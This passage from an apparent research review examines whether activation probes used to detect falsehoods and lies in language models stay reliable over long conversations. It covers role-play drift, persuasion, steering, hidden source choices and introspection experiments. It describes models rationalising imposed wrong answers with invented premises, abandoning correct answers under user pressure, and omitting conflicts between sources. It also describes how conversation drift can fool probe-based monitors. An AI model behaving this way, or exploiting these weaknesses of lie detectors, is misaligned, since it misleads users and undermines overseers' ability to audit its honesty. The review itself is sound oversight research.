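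During the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers, true or false, moved towards "non-factual". The margin doesn't show this shift because it compares two answers to the same question. A detector normally has only the answer that the model gave, so a fixed alarm threshold could start flagging true answers just because the conversation had gone on for a while.

Model size seems to matter too. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest one may be worse at using a long text. Either way, results from small models could make the problem look milder than it is in the much larger models that auditors care about.

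### Role-play as an explanation

Lampinen and colleagues think that the activations change to fit whatever role the model is playing. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung with whichever side was speaking, and a model can't plausibly lose and regain a belief with every message. In another test, they added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered much of the way but stayed below zero.

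Stories had a much weaker effect. The margin hardly changed after the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it changed only somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious. The content of the text therefore matters less than whether the text presents the model itself as making the claims.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report evidence against the role-play explanation. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. For each, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. With a detailed prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time. But a truth probe from the ordinary model gave the character's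 beliefs scores close to those of the other falsehoods. The beliefs scored slightly higher for all 15 characters, but they did not move to the "true" side.

Training produced larger shifts. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, this training raised Llama's scores for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Training on in-character answers raised the scores for the characters' beliefs by only 0.05.

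The Darwin prompt did not reverse the truth probe, which suggests that playing a role is not enough to do so. The chakras conversation may have had a different effect because it contains several turns in which the model seems to have made the claims itself. The difference may also come from where the probes were applied. Sturgeon and colleagues applied them at the end of a plain statement in the user's message, before any reply was due, whereas Lampinen and colleagues applied them at a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, where the expected answer is easy to confuse with the true one. The first explanation looks somewhat stronger, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statement into the model's turn. The two studies also used different models, so the question is still open.

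Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few conversations and a narrow range of concepts. Asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. They don't know what mechanism produces the reversals. They also can't easily test whether the factuality direction influences the answer, because they read that direction after the answer is in the text.

### Steering after a long conversation

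Lampinen and colleagues tested cause and effect with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. This required a direction at the token before the answer, so they fitted a new one that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". They again used general questions, with and without opposite day.

Steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. An intervention that works in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

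This experiment involves activations from before the answer but doesn't track a belief from there to a later point. It also can't confirm that the factuality directions affect behaviour, because those directions come from a different token.

### A probe frozen after the first answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes closer to measuring persistence, because the model answers the same short factual question twice, over two turns. Between the two answers, the user sends one of four messages: asking for the answer again, agreeing with it, disputing it and offering a wrong alternative, or disputing it and supplying the right answer.

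Tran averages the last layer's activations over the tokens of the first answer and trains a linear probe to predict whether that answer is correct. Tran then applies the probe, without retraining it, to the average activation over each answer, rescaled using the means and variances of the first answers' activations.

For comparison, Tran also measures P(True). The model gets a forced choice between calling its answer true and calling it false, and P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions:

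| User's message | Wrong answers put right | Right answers abandoned | Mean change in probe score | Mean change in P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Disputes, offers a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Disputes, supplies the right answer | 65 | 15 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

The most important cases are the 81 answers that were wrong at first and still wrong after the user asked again. On these, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38, while P(True) rose by 0.012. The score also rose, by 0.64, when the model switched to a right answer that the user had supplied. A measure of truth should rise after such a switch, but not when the answer stays wrong. Tran therefore calls the score a "persistence readout", meaning that it tracks the answer the model currently holds.

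The word "persistence" fits some of the results poorly, because a model that has just adopted the user's correction hasn't persisted with anything. When the user talked the model out of a right answer, the score fell by 0.35, although the model held the new answer just as it had held the old one. In those cases the probe moved in the direction a truth probe should.

Persuasion also made the probe worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Tran tested this on questions not used to train the probe, using the message that disputes the answer and offers a wrong one. Sequence likelihood here is the probability the model assigns to the wording of its own answer.

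| Measure | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.564 | 0.729 |

P(True) started out as accurate as the probe and stayed that accurate, so asking the model still separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones. When the model had dropped a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.845 on average, meaning that the model mostly rejected the new answer when asked about it directly. This is the closest of Tran's results to a lie, because the model had just given the right answer.

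Tran attributes the probe's fall from 0.848 to 0.649 to persistence, but part of the fall may simply be because the probe was trained on answers the model produced unaided, while many of the wrong answers after persuasion came from the user. Simply asking the model to answer again would be a cleaner test of persistence, since nearly all the answers stay the same, but the comparison in the table covers only persuasion, on one model and one set of questions.

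### Which results held up

Tran's initial analysis used the probe on the same questions it had been trained on, and the probe could separate the first answers to those questions perfectly. In that analysis, the rise on persistent errors appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, both when the user asked again and when the user agreed.

This makes a rise on wrong answers almost inevitable. A perfect probe scores them near 0 at the first turn, so if the activations change, the score can do little but rise. Right answers start near 1 and have almost no room to rise. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B fit this account. When the user asked again, the scores of all 200 answers rose by a total of about 30 (200 × 0.15). Essentially all of that rise came from the 81 persistent errors, whose scores rose by a total of about 31.

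Tran then trained the probe in five rounds and scored each question only with a probe that had never used it. These are the changes on persistent errors:

| Model | User asks again | User agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.321 | +0.324 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.201 | +0.119 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.067 | +0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.100 | +0.117 |

The effect remained on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For Qwen2-7B, both 95% intervals include zero, and for Mistral and Phi-4 the changes were negative. Tran also trained probes on shuffled labels, which can't have learned anything about correctness. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of these probes rose as much as the real one. On Mistral, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, between 29% and 59% of them rose at least as much as the real probe had in the original analysis.

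The evidence from Llama is weaker than it looks in the table. The model often failed to stop after its answer and repeated itself, which inflated the original scores. Once Tran cut off the repetitions, the rise in the original kind of analysis shrank from 0.865 to 0.333 on the main trivia questions. On two other datasets, it shrank to about 0.03. Qwen2.5-7B is therefore the only model with solid support.

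Qwen2.5-7B repeated 67 of its 81 persistent errors word for word, and the score still rose by 0.397 on those, so new wording doesn't explain the effect in this model. It is unclear whether the rise is related to keeping the answer or only to the answer coming later in a conversation. Tran planned to check this by reading the answers again without the dialogue, but this method could not reproduce the original activations closely enough to be useful.

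The persistence result came from exploring the data after both of the predictions Tran registered before data collection had failed. The first was that, after misleading persuasion, the frozen probe would predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence would. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second was that stated confidence would rise under persuasion while the probe's score would not, but stated confidence fell by 0.17.

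Two later preregistered experiments tested only how hard persistent errors are to correct. Supplying the right answer usually worked, but asking again, starting a new chat or offering the option to abstain rarely did. A new chat corrected almost nothing, which is unsurprising because the software always picked the most probable token, but the result does suggest that most of these errors were honest mistakes. If a model never had the right answer, a rising score on its error is not evidence that the truth has been overwritten.

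### Lost knowledge or a different measure?

Tran's results suggest that the probe measures something other than truth. If persuasion had destroyed the model's knowledge, P(True) should have become less accurate along with the probe. However, P(True) comes from asking the model a new question, so it shows that the model could still judge the answer but doesn't establish that the activations at the answer tokens contained that judgement.

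Jayabahu shows that a probe can fail completely even though the truth is still present in the activations it reads. In conversations with the ally, the secret bit and the answer the model is expected to give are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations might have learned either one. With the rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the expected answer is 1 minus its AUROC for the truth. A very low AUROC for the truth therefore means a very high one for the expected answer.

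Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations, with the bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. An auditor with only the first probe would have concluded that the model represented almost every lie as the truth.

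The second probe's perfect score may partly reflect its training set, which was about twice as large. The probe may also be reading a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. When Gemma had to work the bit out, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is harder to explain by copying. But in that version Gemma lied to the rival only part of the time. Jayabahu doesn't show that this kind of confusion explains the results of any other study.

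A flaw in the probe is a plausible explanation for what Lampinen and colleagues found. Opposite-day training separates the truth from an answer that the user has asked the model to invert, but not from an answer that suits a role the model has taken on over several turns. To test whether the model had lost the knowledge, researchers could train a new probe on answers from several role-play conversations, labeled true or false, and apply it to another conversation. If the new probe succeeded, the truth would still be readable and the original probe would have been at fault.

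Until someone does this, the swings between the two sides of the argument and the partial recovery after criticism are the best evidence that Gemma's knowledge survived, but a temporary change in what the model treats as true would also produce them. Tran mentions Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who found that when two models work together, one model's assertion can shift how the other represents the truth of a proposition.

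Under either explanation, a frozen probe applied late in a conversation may rate a false claim as true. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Better training data can fix a probe that misreads the activations, but if the model's representation of what is true really changes during a conversation, the auditor needs a reading from before the change.

### The missing before-and-after experiment

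Both studies take their first reading from answer tokens. Lampinen and colleagues read at a "Yes" or "No" that is already in the text, and Tran averages over the tokens of the first answer. They compare one answer with a later one, so neither can show what changes when a model first answers. If writing a false answer immediately overwrote the model's representation of the truth, their baselines would already include that change.

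The baselines give some reason to doubt that this happens. Lampinen and colleagues put false answers into Gemma's turn with no earlier conversation, and the probe still rated them as less factual than the true ones. A false answer in the model's own message therefore doesn't erase the signal at the answer token. But Gemma had not chosen those answers, and the test didn't cover later tokens.

No study has turned up that follows one belief from just before an answer to just after it with a single fixed probe. Several come close:

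- Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probed five open models before and after they answered. The later activations gave better calibrated predictions of whether the answer was right, but each point had its own probe and its own prompt.
- Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, read the same answers at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. Probes trained on Hindi or English and tested on a mixture of the two did better after the answer in all six comparisons, by 0.010 to 0.058 in AUROC. These were also separate probes, and they predicted errors, not lies.
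- *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tracks error detection from just before the first output token to a few tokens later. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC slipped from 0.630 to 0.601. At that stage a model may not have reached the substance of its answer.
- *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reads only at the last token before the answer. It suggests that instructions to deceive change which word the late layers select and leave the facts in place. However, its probes predicted the model's output, which can't establish that the facts survived.

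Okcu and colleagues questioned an agent about its surroundings before and after it committed to a move, but always before it wrote the move. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the token before an answer with the line break after it, but it studies the confidence a model states, which seems to form after the answer.

One reason for the gap may be that the usual probe, which detects false statements, has nothing to classify until the model makes a statement. The experiment needs a probe for something that exists both before and after the answer, such as which city the model treats as Australia's capital. Jayabahu's probes qualify because they read the secret bit, not whether an answer is truthful. Jayabahu applied them up to the point where the model answers, and could extend the experiment by reading the bit at the tokens that follow.

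A clean version could start from one text, such as the Canberra exchange up to the word "is". One copy continues with "Sydney" and the other with "Canberra", and the same neutral sentences follow in both. The activations up to "is" are identical, so any later difference must come from the answer. If a false answer overwrites the true one in the activations, the probe's reading should move towards Sydney in the first copy and stay at Canberra in the second.

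A third copy, in which the customer mentions Sydney and the model gives no answer, would show whether the word alone has this effect. The probe's training data would need to include tokens from before and after answers, so that a change in token position didn't look like a change in belief. The experiment would also need questions that the model reliably gets right without pressure, since otherwise it would be tracking the model's mistakes instead of its lies.

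## Experiments that alter activations or block attention

A probe can predict an answer from activations that play no part in producing it. To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes too. They have three main ways to do this:

- Steering changes the activations h to h + αw, where w is a direction, often a probe's, and α sets the strength.
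- Patching replaces the activations at one token and layer with those from a different run.
- Attention knockout sets the attention weight a(i, j) to zero, so that token i can't take information directly from token j.

Everything else in the run stays the same, so any difference in the output must come from the intervention. But it may not come from the property the researchers had in mind. A large enough change to the activations in any direction will disrupt a model, so good experiments include a change of the same size in a random direction.

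### Steering towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues trained probes that could predict most final answers from activations at the last token before the reasoning. To test whether a probe's direction also affects the answer, they steered the same five models along it. On questions a model had answered correctly, they pushed its activations towards the wrong answer at every token it wrote. For comparison, they also pushed along random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's.

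Pushing activations along the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing them along random directions for every model and task. Strong random pushes still changed about half of the answers, as expected if the model were only guessing between yes and no. The gap was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes changed fewer answers in these larger models.

The steered models sometimes justified a wrong answer by inventing a premise. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and so judged a sentence about him to be plausible. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. A small Qwen model worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that the sports car was the newest.

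Cox and colleagues had another language model sort the responses. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as having invented premises, 40 as having conclusions that didn't follow, and 108 as having both faults. The share with both faults grew as the steering got stronger, so some of these errors probably reflect general damage to the steered model's reasoning. In an earlier version of the experiment, on Gemma 2 9B alone, the two faults were more clearly separated. Of 69 steered answers about sport, 34 had true premises but conclusions that didn't follow, and 31 rested on invented premises.

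Cox and colleagues argue, fairly convincingly, that random damage would rarely produce a false premise that happens to support the new answer. They also think that when a conclusion doesn't follow from the written reasoning, the answer has bypassed that reasoning. This argument is weaker because the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so a push towards "yes" could have produced the word "yes" regardless of the reasoning. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

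The experiment also altered activations only at tokens after the one where the probe had found the early answer. It therefore shows that the direction can influence an answer, but not that the model's own early state does. A more direct test would replace the activations at that earlier token with those from a question that has the opposite answer, then let the model reason without further intervention.

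Steering may also have changed the model's factual beliefs. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe's directions into vocabulary, they often found general concepts such as "impossible" or "unlikely", not answer labels. A model steered towards "plausible" might come to represent Messi as a basketball player, and its reasoning would then faithfully reflect a false belief. Asking the steered model separately which sport Messi plays would help distinguish a changed belief from a rationalisation.

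The results are good evidence that small models can write reasons to fit an answer that researchers have imposed on them, but they don't establish how often the models do so without steering. For example, Gemma 2 9B's answers about sport were easy to predict before the reasoning, but 52% of a sample of its correct answers changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning, so the changed answers evidently still depended on the text.

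Models trained to reason at length may depend more on their written reasoning. In GPT-OSS 20B, steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes, even on anachronisms, where a probe could predict the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning increases this dependence. They tested only one such model, and a different steering method might have worked better, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings from small models carry over to current reasoning models.

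### A choice between sources that the answer leaves out

A model's answer can also hide a choice between conflicting sources without containing any false reasoning. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B pairs of documents that contradicted each other. In one pair, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model usually gave one of the two answers without mentioning the disagreement.

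Assefa and Cho averaged the activations for answers from each document and used the difference as a direction. On new questions, it identified the document behind the answer with an AUROC of 0.994. They then steered along it in 200 cases:

| Steering | Share of answers from document 2 | Switches to document 2 | Switches to document 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | – | – |
| Towards document 2 | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
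| Towards document 1 | 32.2% | 1 | 35 |

Random directions left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%. The steering direction also kept working when Assefa and Cho swapped the order of the documents, so it doesn't just encode which document came first. Steering had a real but very weak effect in a second model, Gemma 3 1B, where it changed 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

The signal was strongest when averaged over the answer tokens and much weaker at the end of the prompt, which gives little support to the title's suggestion that the model settles on a source before it answers. The signal may partly reflect which answer the model was already writing. Han and colleagues found the same problem with probes that read the next word.

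Whether the model would mention the conflict was a separate matter and could be read earlier, best just before the response began and at layer 17 instead of layer 13. Even when the prompt asked Qwen to describe any disagreement, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses. Assefa and Cho took 109 cases where Qwen hadn't mentioned the conflict and didn't seem to know the answer from training. Steering along directions linked to disclosure got it to mention the conflict in up to 46 of them. In the Pokémon example, the steered model gave both dates and explained that the documents couldn't settle the question.

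These experiments show that the state behind a model's answer can differ from the state behind its openness about that answer. An auditor who reads activations only at "Sydney" might learn which answer the model chose but miss an earlier sign that it would leave out the reason. The experiments involved no chain of thought, so they don't show that written reasoning is unfaithful.

### Where the signal at a finished answer comes from

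A truth probe at the answer tokens might rely on a comparison between the answer and the question, or on something about the answer alone. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* separates these possibilities in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions.

A probe first judges whether an answer is correct. The experiment then blocks attention to the key words of the question from every later token, at every layer up to the one the probe reads. In the study's terms, the answer is question-anchored if the probe's verdict flips and answer-anchored if it stays the same. Blocking attention to random words in the question had almost no effect, so the flips don't come merely from disturbing the model.

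Sorting answers this way always produces two groups, even if there is only one mechanism that varies in strength. A measure of how much each verdict depends on attention to the question gives better evidence for two mechanisms, because its values form two clusters, one near zero.

Two further tests support the sorting. In one, the study replaced the subject of a correctly answered question with another question's subject, which made the answer wrong. The probe's verdict flipped far more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In the other, the study removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's verdicts shifted substantially for question-anchored answers but barely moved for answer-anchored ones. Like the knockout, both tests take away information from the question, so they mainly confirm that the groups are stable.

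Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to concern well-known people and places, while answer-anchored ones tended to concern obscure ones. This makes sense, because a model can check "Columbia" against "the capital of South Carolina" only if it knows the capital, and otherwise it can use only the answer itself.

A model can lie about a fact only if it has the correct information, so most lies about facts should fall in the question-anchored group. The study tested errors, not lies, but its results suggest that a late reading would need the question to still be available. At the "No" in the Canberra exchange, the model can still attend to both the question and "Sydney", so it can compare them again or use a comparison it has already made. If the system has deleted the question, "Sydney" alone is neither true nor false. The full sentence "The capital of Australia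 is Sydney" would work better because it repeats the question.

An answer-anchored signal should remain when the model can't access the question, since the model can recompute it from the answer alone. But it would be less useful for detecting lies, because it seems to indicate whether an answer looks like an error, and a fluent lie about a familiar fact may not look like one.

Neither pathway requires the model to preserve a belief from before it answered, so if a late reading detects a falsehood, it may reflect a new judgement of the text. The study took no readings after the last token of the answer, so it can't show that either signal lasts into the next turn.

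The distinction helps with detection. The study trained a detector that adjusts how strongly the answer tokens attend to the question, depending on which pathway the activations indicate. In Llama 3 8B, this raised AUROC from 0.887 to 0.940 on one set of questions and from 0.702 to 0.791 on another. Asking the same model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56, below the 0.85 that Tran measured with this method. The study used a base version of Llama 3 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and this may explain the difference.

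### Words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use their activations from before an answer when someone later asks about it. The experiment has four steps:

1. The model reads a sentence and is supposed to reply with the word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter writes the reply instead, using an unrelated word such as "bread".
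3. The next message asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually calls it an accident.
4. The experimenter repeats the conversation but adds a vector for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The text stays the same.

To get the vector, Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.

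Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word less often when Lindsey added the vector for that word. It sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding a vector for an unrelated word did not reduce the rate, and neither did adding the matching vector after the inserted reply, at the question about it. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, though many of the others showed it to some degree.

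Changing a model's activations from before its answer changed its later account of that answer. This is the most direct evidence that the account can depend on those earlier activations, because the change would have had no effect if the model could no longer use its earlier state after writing the answer.

Lindsey interprets the result as the model checking the reply against its earlier intention. A simpler possibility is that the model uses the altered activations to work out again what it would have said. Adding "bread" to the activations at the sentence makes bread a natural association for that sentence, so the model could arrive at "bread" without ever having stored an intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the vector hadn't overwritten the text, but it could still have changed the sentence's associations. Lindsey acknowledges that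 the model could be drawing on anything from the raw input to a fully formed intention.

The two explanations have similar implications for an auditor. Under either one, the reply to a follow-up question contains some information about the earlier state but can also be wrong, since the model accepted responsibility for a word it had never chosen. A model that chose "Sydney" itself may also process the follow-up question differently from one whose answer someone else wrote. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, raise a related worry about safety research, which often inserts text into a model's replies. If models can recognise the insertion and act on it, such tests become less valid. The same concern applies to drift experiments that supply the answer instead of letting the model choose it.

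Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In another experiment, the model had to notice an added concept and name it before the concept appeared in its output. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Steering at that layer had no effect in the experiment with inserted words, where the best layer was just past the middle, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Each experiment also used only one or a few prompts, and nothing like an added concept occurs in ordinary use.

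### Attempts to replicate the result

Most follow-up work tests whether models detect added concepts, not whether they disown inserted words. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report the experiment most relevant to late readings in *Latent Introspection*. They added a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was fixed, so any information about the concept had to come from the stored keys and values of the first turn.

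Asked plainly, the model nearly always said no. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an added concept and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, those figures became 0.8% and 39.9%. But the same document had very different effects on other models:

| Model | Balanced accuracy without the document | Balanced accuracy with it |
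|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

An accuracy below 50% means that Llama answered "yes" less often when there was a concept to detect than when there was none. The wording of the question mattered just as much. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the 32B model only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, its accuracy was 84% with meaningless filler text in place of the document. But a model could answer that question from the concept itself, without detecting that anyone had added it.

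The activations contained information that was missing from the model's answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens at the token before the answer and found that the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 of 64, approached 100% near layer 60, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. They could also sometimes identify which of nine concepts they had added. With the best prompt, the readout near the top of the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread". An auditor who reads activations at a follow-up reply should therefore try layers somewhat below the top, since the final layers may already have shifted towards a denial.

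Some of these denials may be partly a result of training, even when the model's activations contain evidence for "yes". According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing directions linked to refusals raised detection in Gemma 3 27B from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

Other researchers doubt that these experiments measure introspection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that adding a concept can simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey had tested for this with unrelated questions and found no such increase in Opus 4.1. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost none for questions with obvious answers, but for confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" changed by up to 25.8 percentage points. *Introspection or entropy?*, which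 repeats the detection experiment on 14 open models, attributes the changes to how confident the model already was in "yes" or "no". On that account, obvious questions are a poor control because the model is too sure of its answers for an added concept to shift them.

This objection is weaker against the test with inserted words, because a general shift towards one answer should appear whichever concept the experimenter adds, and also when the concept is added after the inserted word. But the test has had less independent scrutiny. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) includes a related test on Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt says there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, and tells the model to look for unnatural phrasing and abrupt changes of style. A model can find those in the text, so a correct verdict alone would not show that it had used its earlier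 activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest instead that models detect that something is unusual but not what caused it. They added a third condition to the detection experiment, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to the activations. Four open models often reported these cases as injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. Something similar could explain the disowned words, since "bread" seems out of place after an unrelated sentence, but less so when the concept has been added beforehand.

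This explanation casts doubt on introspection in the strong sense, where a model represents its own states as its own. It is less of a problem for lie detection, because a probe needs only some trace of the earlier state at the token it reads, whether or not the model can recognise that trace as its own.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such traces reach later tokens. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the model's activations on one of them. They then trained a probe at the last token of the prompt to identify that sentence. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model's developers have released versions from throughout its training.

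| Version of the model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was therefore readable long before the model could report it. Even in networks with random weights, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% when nothing had been altered. Attention seems to carry some information forward without training.

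The added vectors were very large, four times the length of typical activations in the trained models and eight times in the random ones. A model's knowledge that it is lying may change its activations much less. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the accuracy of the released model's own reports fell to 37.7%. Probes that they had not retrained also did worse when they changed the text or the numbering. The same weakness makes a frozen probe hard to interpret over a long conversation.

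None of these experiments involved a lie. To apply Lindsey's method to a lie, researchers could steer the activations before "Sydney" towards the belief that Sydney is the capital, leave the text unchanged, and check whether a probe's reading at the later "No" changes. If it does, the late reading depends at least partly on what the model represented before it answered.

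## Experiments on what models say after they have answered

Researchers can also study persistence from outputs alone, by asking a model about an answer it has already given. This works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read, and it directly measures how often a model keeps, defends or takes back an answer. It is less reliable for determining what knowledge the model still has.

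### What a reply reveals about knowledge

If the model in the Canberra exchange answers "Sydney" and later answers "Canberra" when asked again, it could still produce the correct answer after giving the false one. One correct reply could be a lucky guess, but repeated correct replies are good evidence that the model retained the knowledge. A wrong reply is much weaker evidence that the model lost it, because the model might be following an instruction or staying consistent with its earlier message, or the sampling software might have picked an unlikely token.

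Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, describe a case similar to the Canberra exchange. They hid a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, in a list of unrelated true ones. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model that it should answer only from the list. Pythia 2.8B, a small model, repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 tests on facts that it got right without the list. Its weights were the same in both cases, so its answers changed without any change in its stored knowledge.

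### Keeping an answer that is still in view

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, designed an experiment to measure how much a model's own answer influences what it says next. It has two stages:

1. The model chooses between two latitudes for a city. The researchers record the probability it gives to each option, which they treat as its confidence.
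2. A new prompt repeats the question, with either the model's answer or "xx" in the place where the answer was. It also gives advice from another model, along with that model's accuracy. The advice agrees, disagrees or is blank. The model then answers again, and the researchers record its confidence in its original choice.

The researchers invented the advising model, so they could set its advice and accuracy as they liked. In their main tests, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with the answer, it changed 85.0% and 39.2% of the time, respectively. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in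 people.

Without the hidden-answer condition, an increase in confidence might mean that answering had changed the model in some lasting way. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so any trace of having answered must be in the text or in activations computed from it. Writing "xx" in place of the answer removes both. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the model's average confidence hardly differed from its confidence at the first stage, so the bias depends on the answer being visible.

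The visible answer might change what later activations represent as true, or it might only make the model more likely to repeat itself. The comparison can't show which, because deleting the answer would remove either effect.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three other explanations. One was that the model just copied its earlier answer. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong number. The model dropped the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying. Of their tests, this one is the closest to a lie, because the conversation contained a false answer that the model could easily recognise as false.

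The bias might also have arisen because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge in the weights. But it remained in a test that used made-up cities and gave all their latitudes in the prompt. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden.

In the last control, the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that the model favours an answer because it is its own. This is reasonable, although a model might also have some reason to trust its own earlier answer more than another model's.

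The same model was too easily swayed by disagreement. Suppose it has 80% confidence in its choice, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. With the answer hidden, the model's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. GPT-4o also showed both effects. A model may therefore retract a correct answer when a user challenges it, so a retraction is not good evidence that the model had been lying.

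### Stated confidence and readiness to stand by an answer

An auditor might ask a model how confident it is in its answer, hoping that low confidence would reveal a falsehood. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what such reports measure. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". "Commitment" in the title means this later decision to stand by the answer, not the point at which the answer stops changing.

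Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt format, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average. If stated confidence mainly measured the chance of being right, it should predict both about equally well. The probabilities that models gave to their answer tokens showed no reliable gap between the two.

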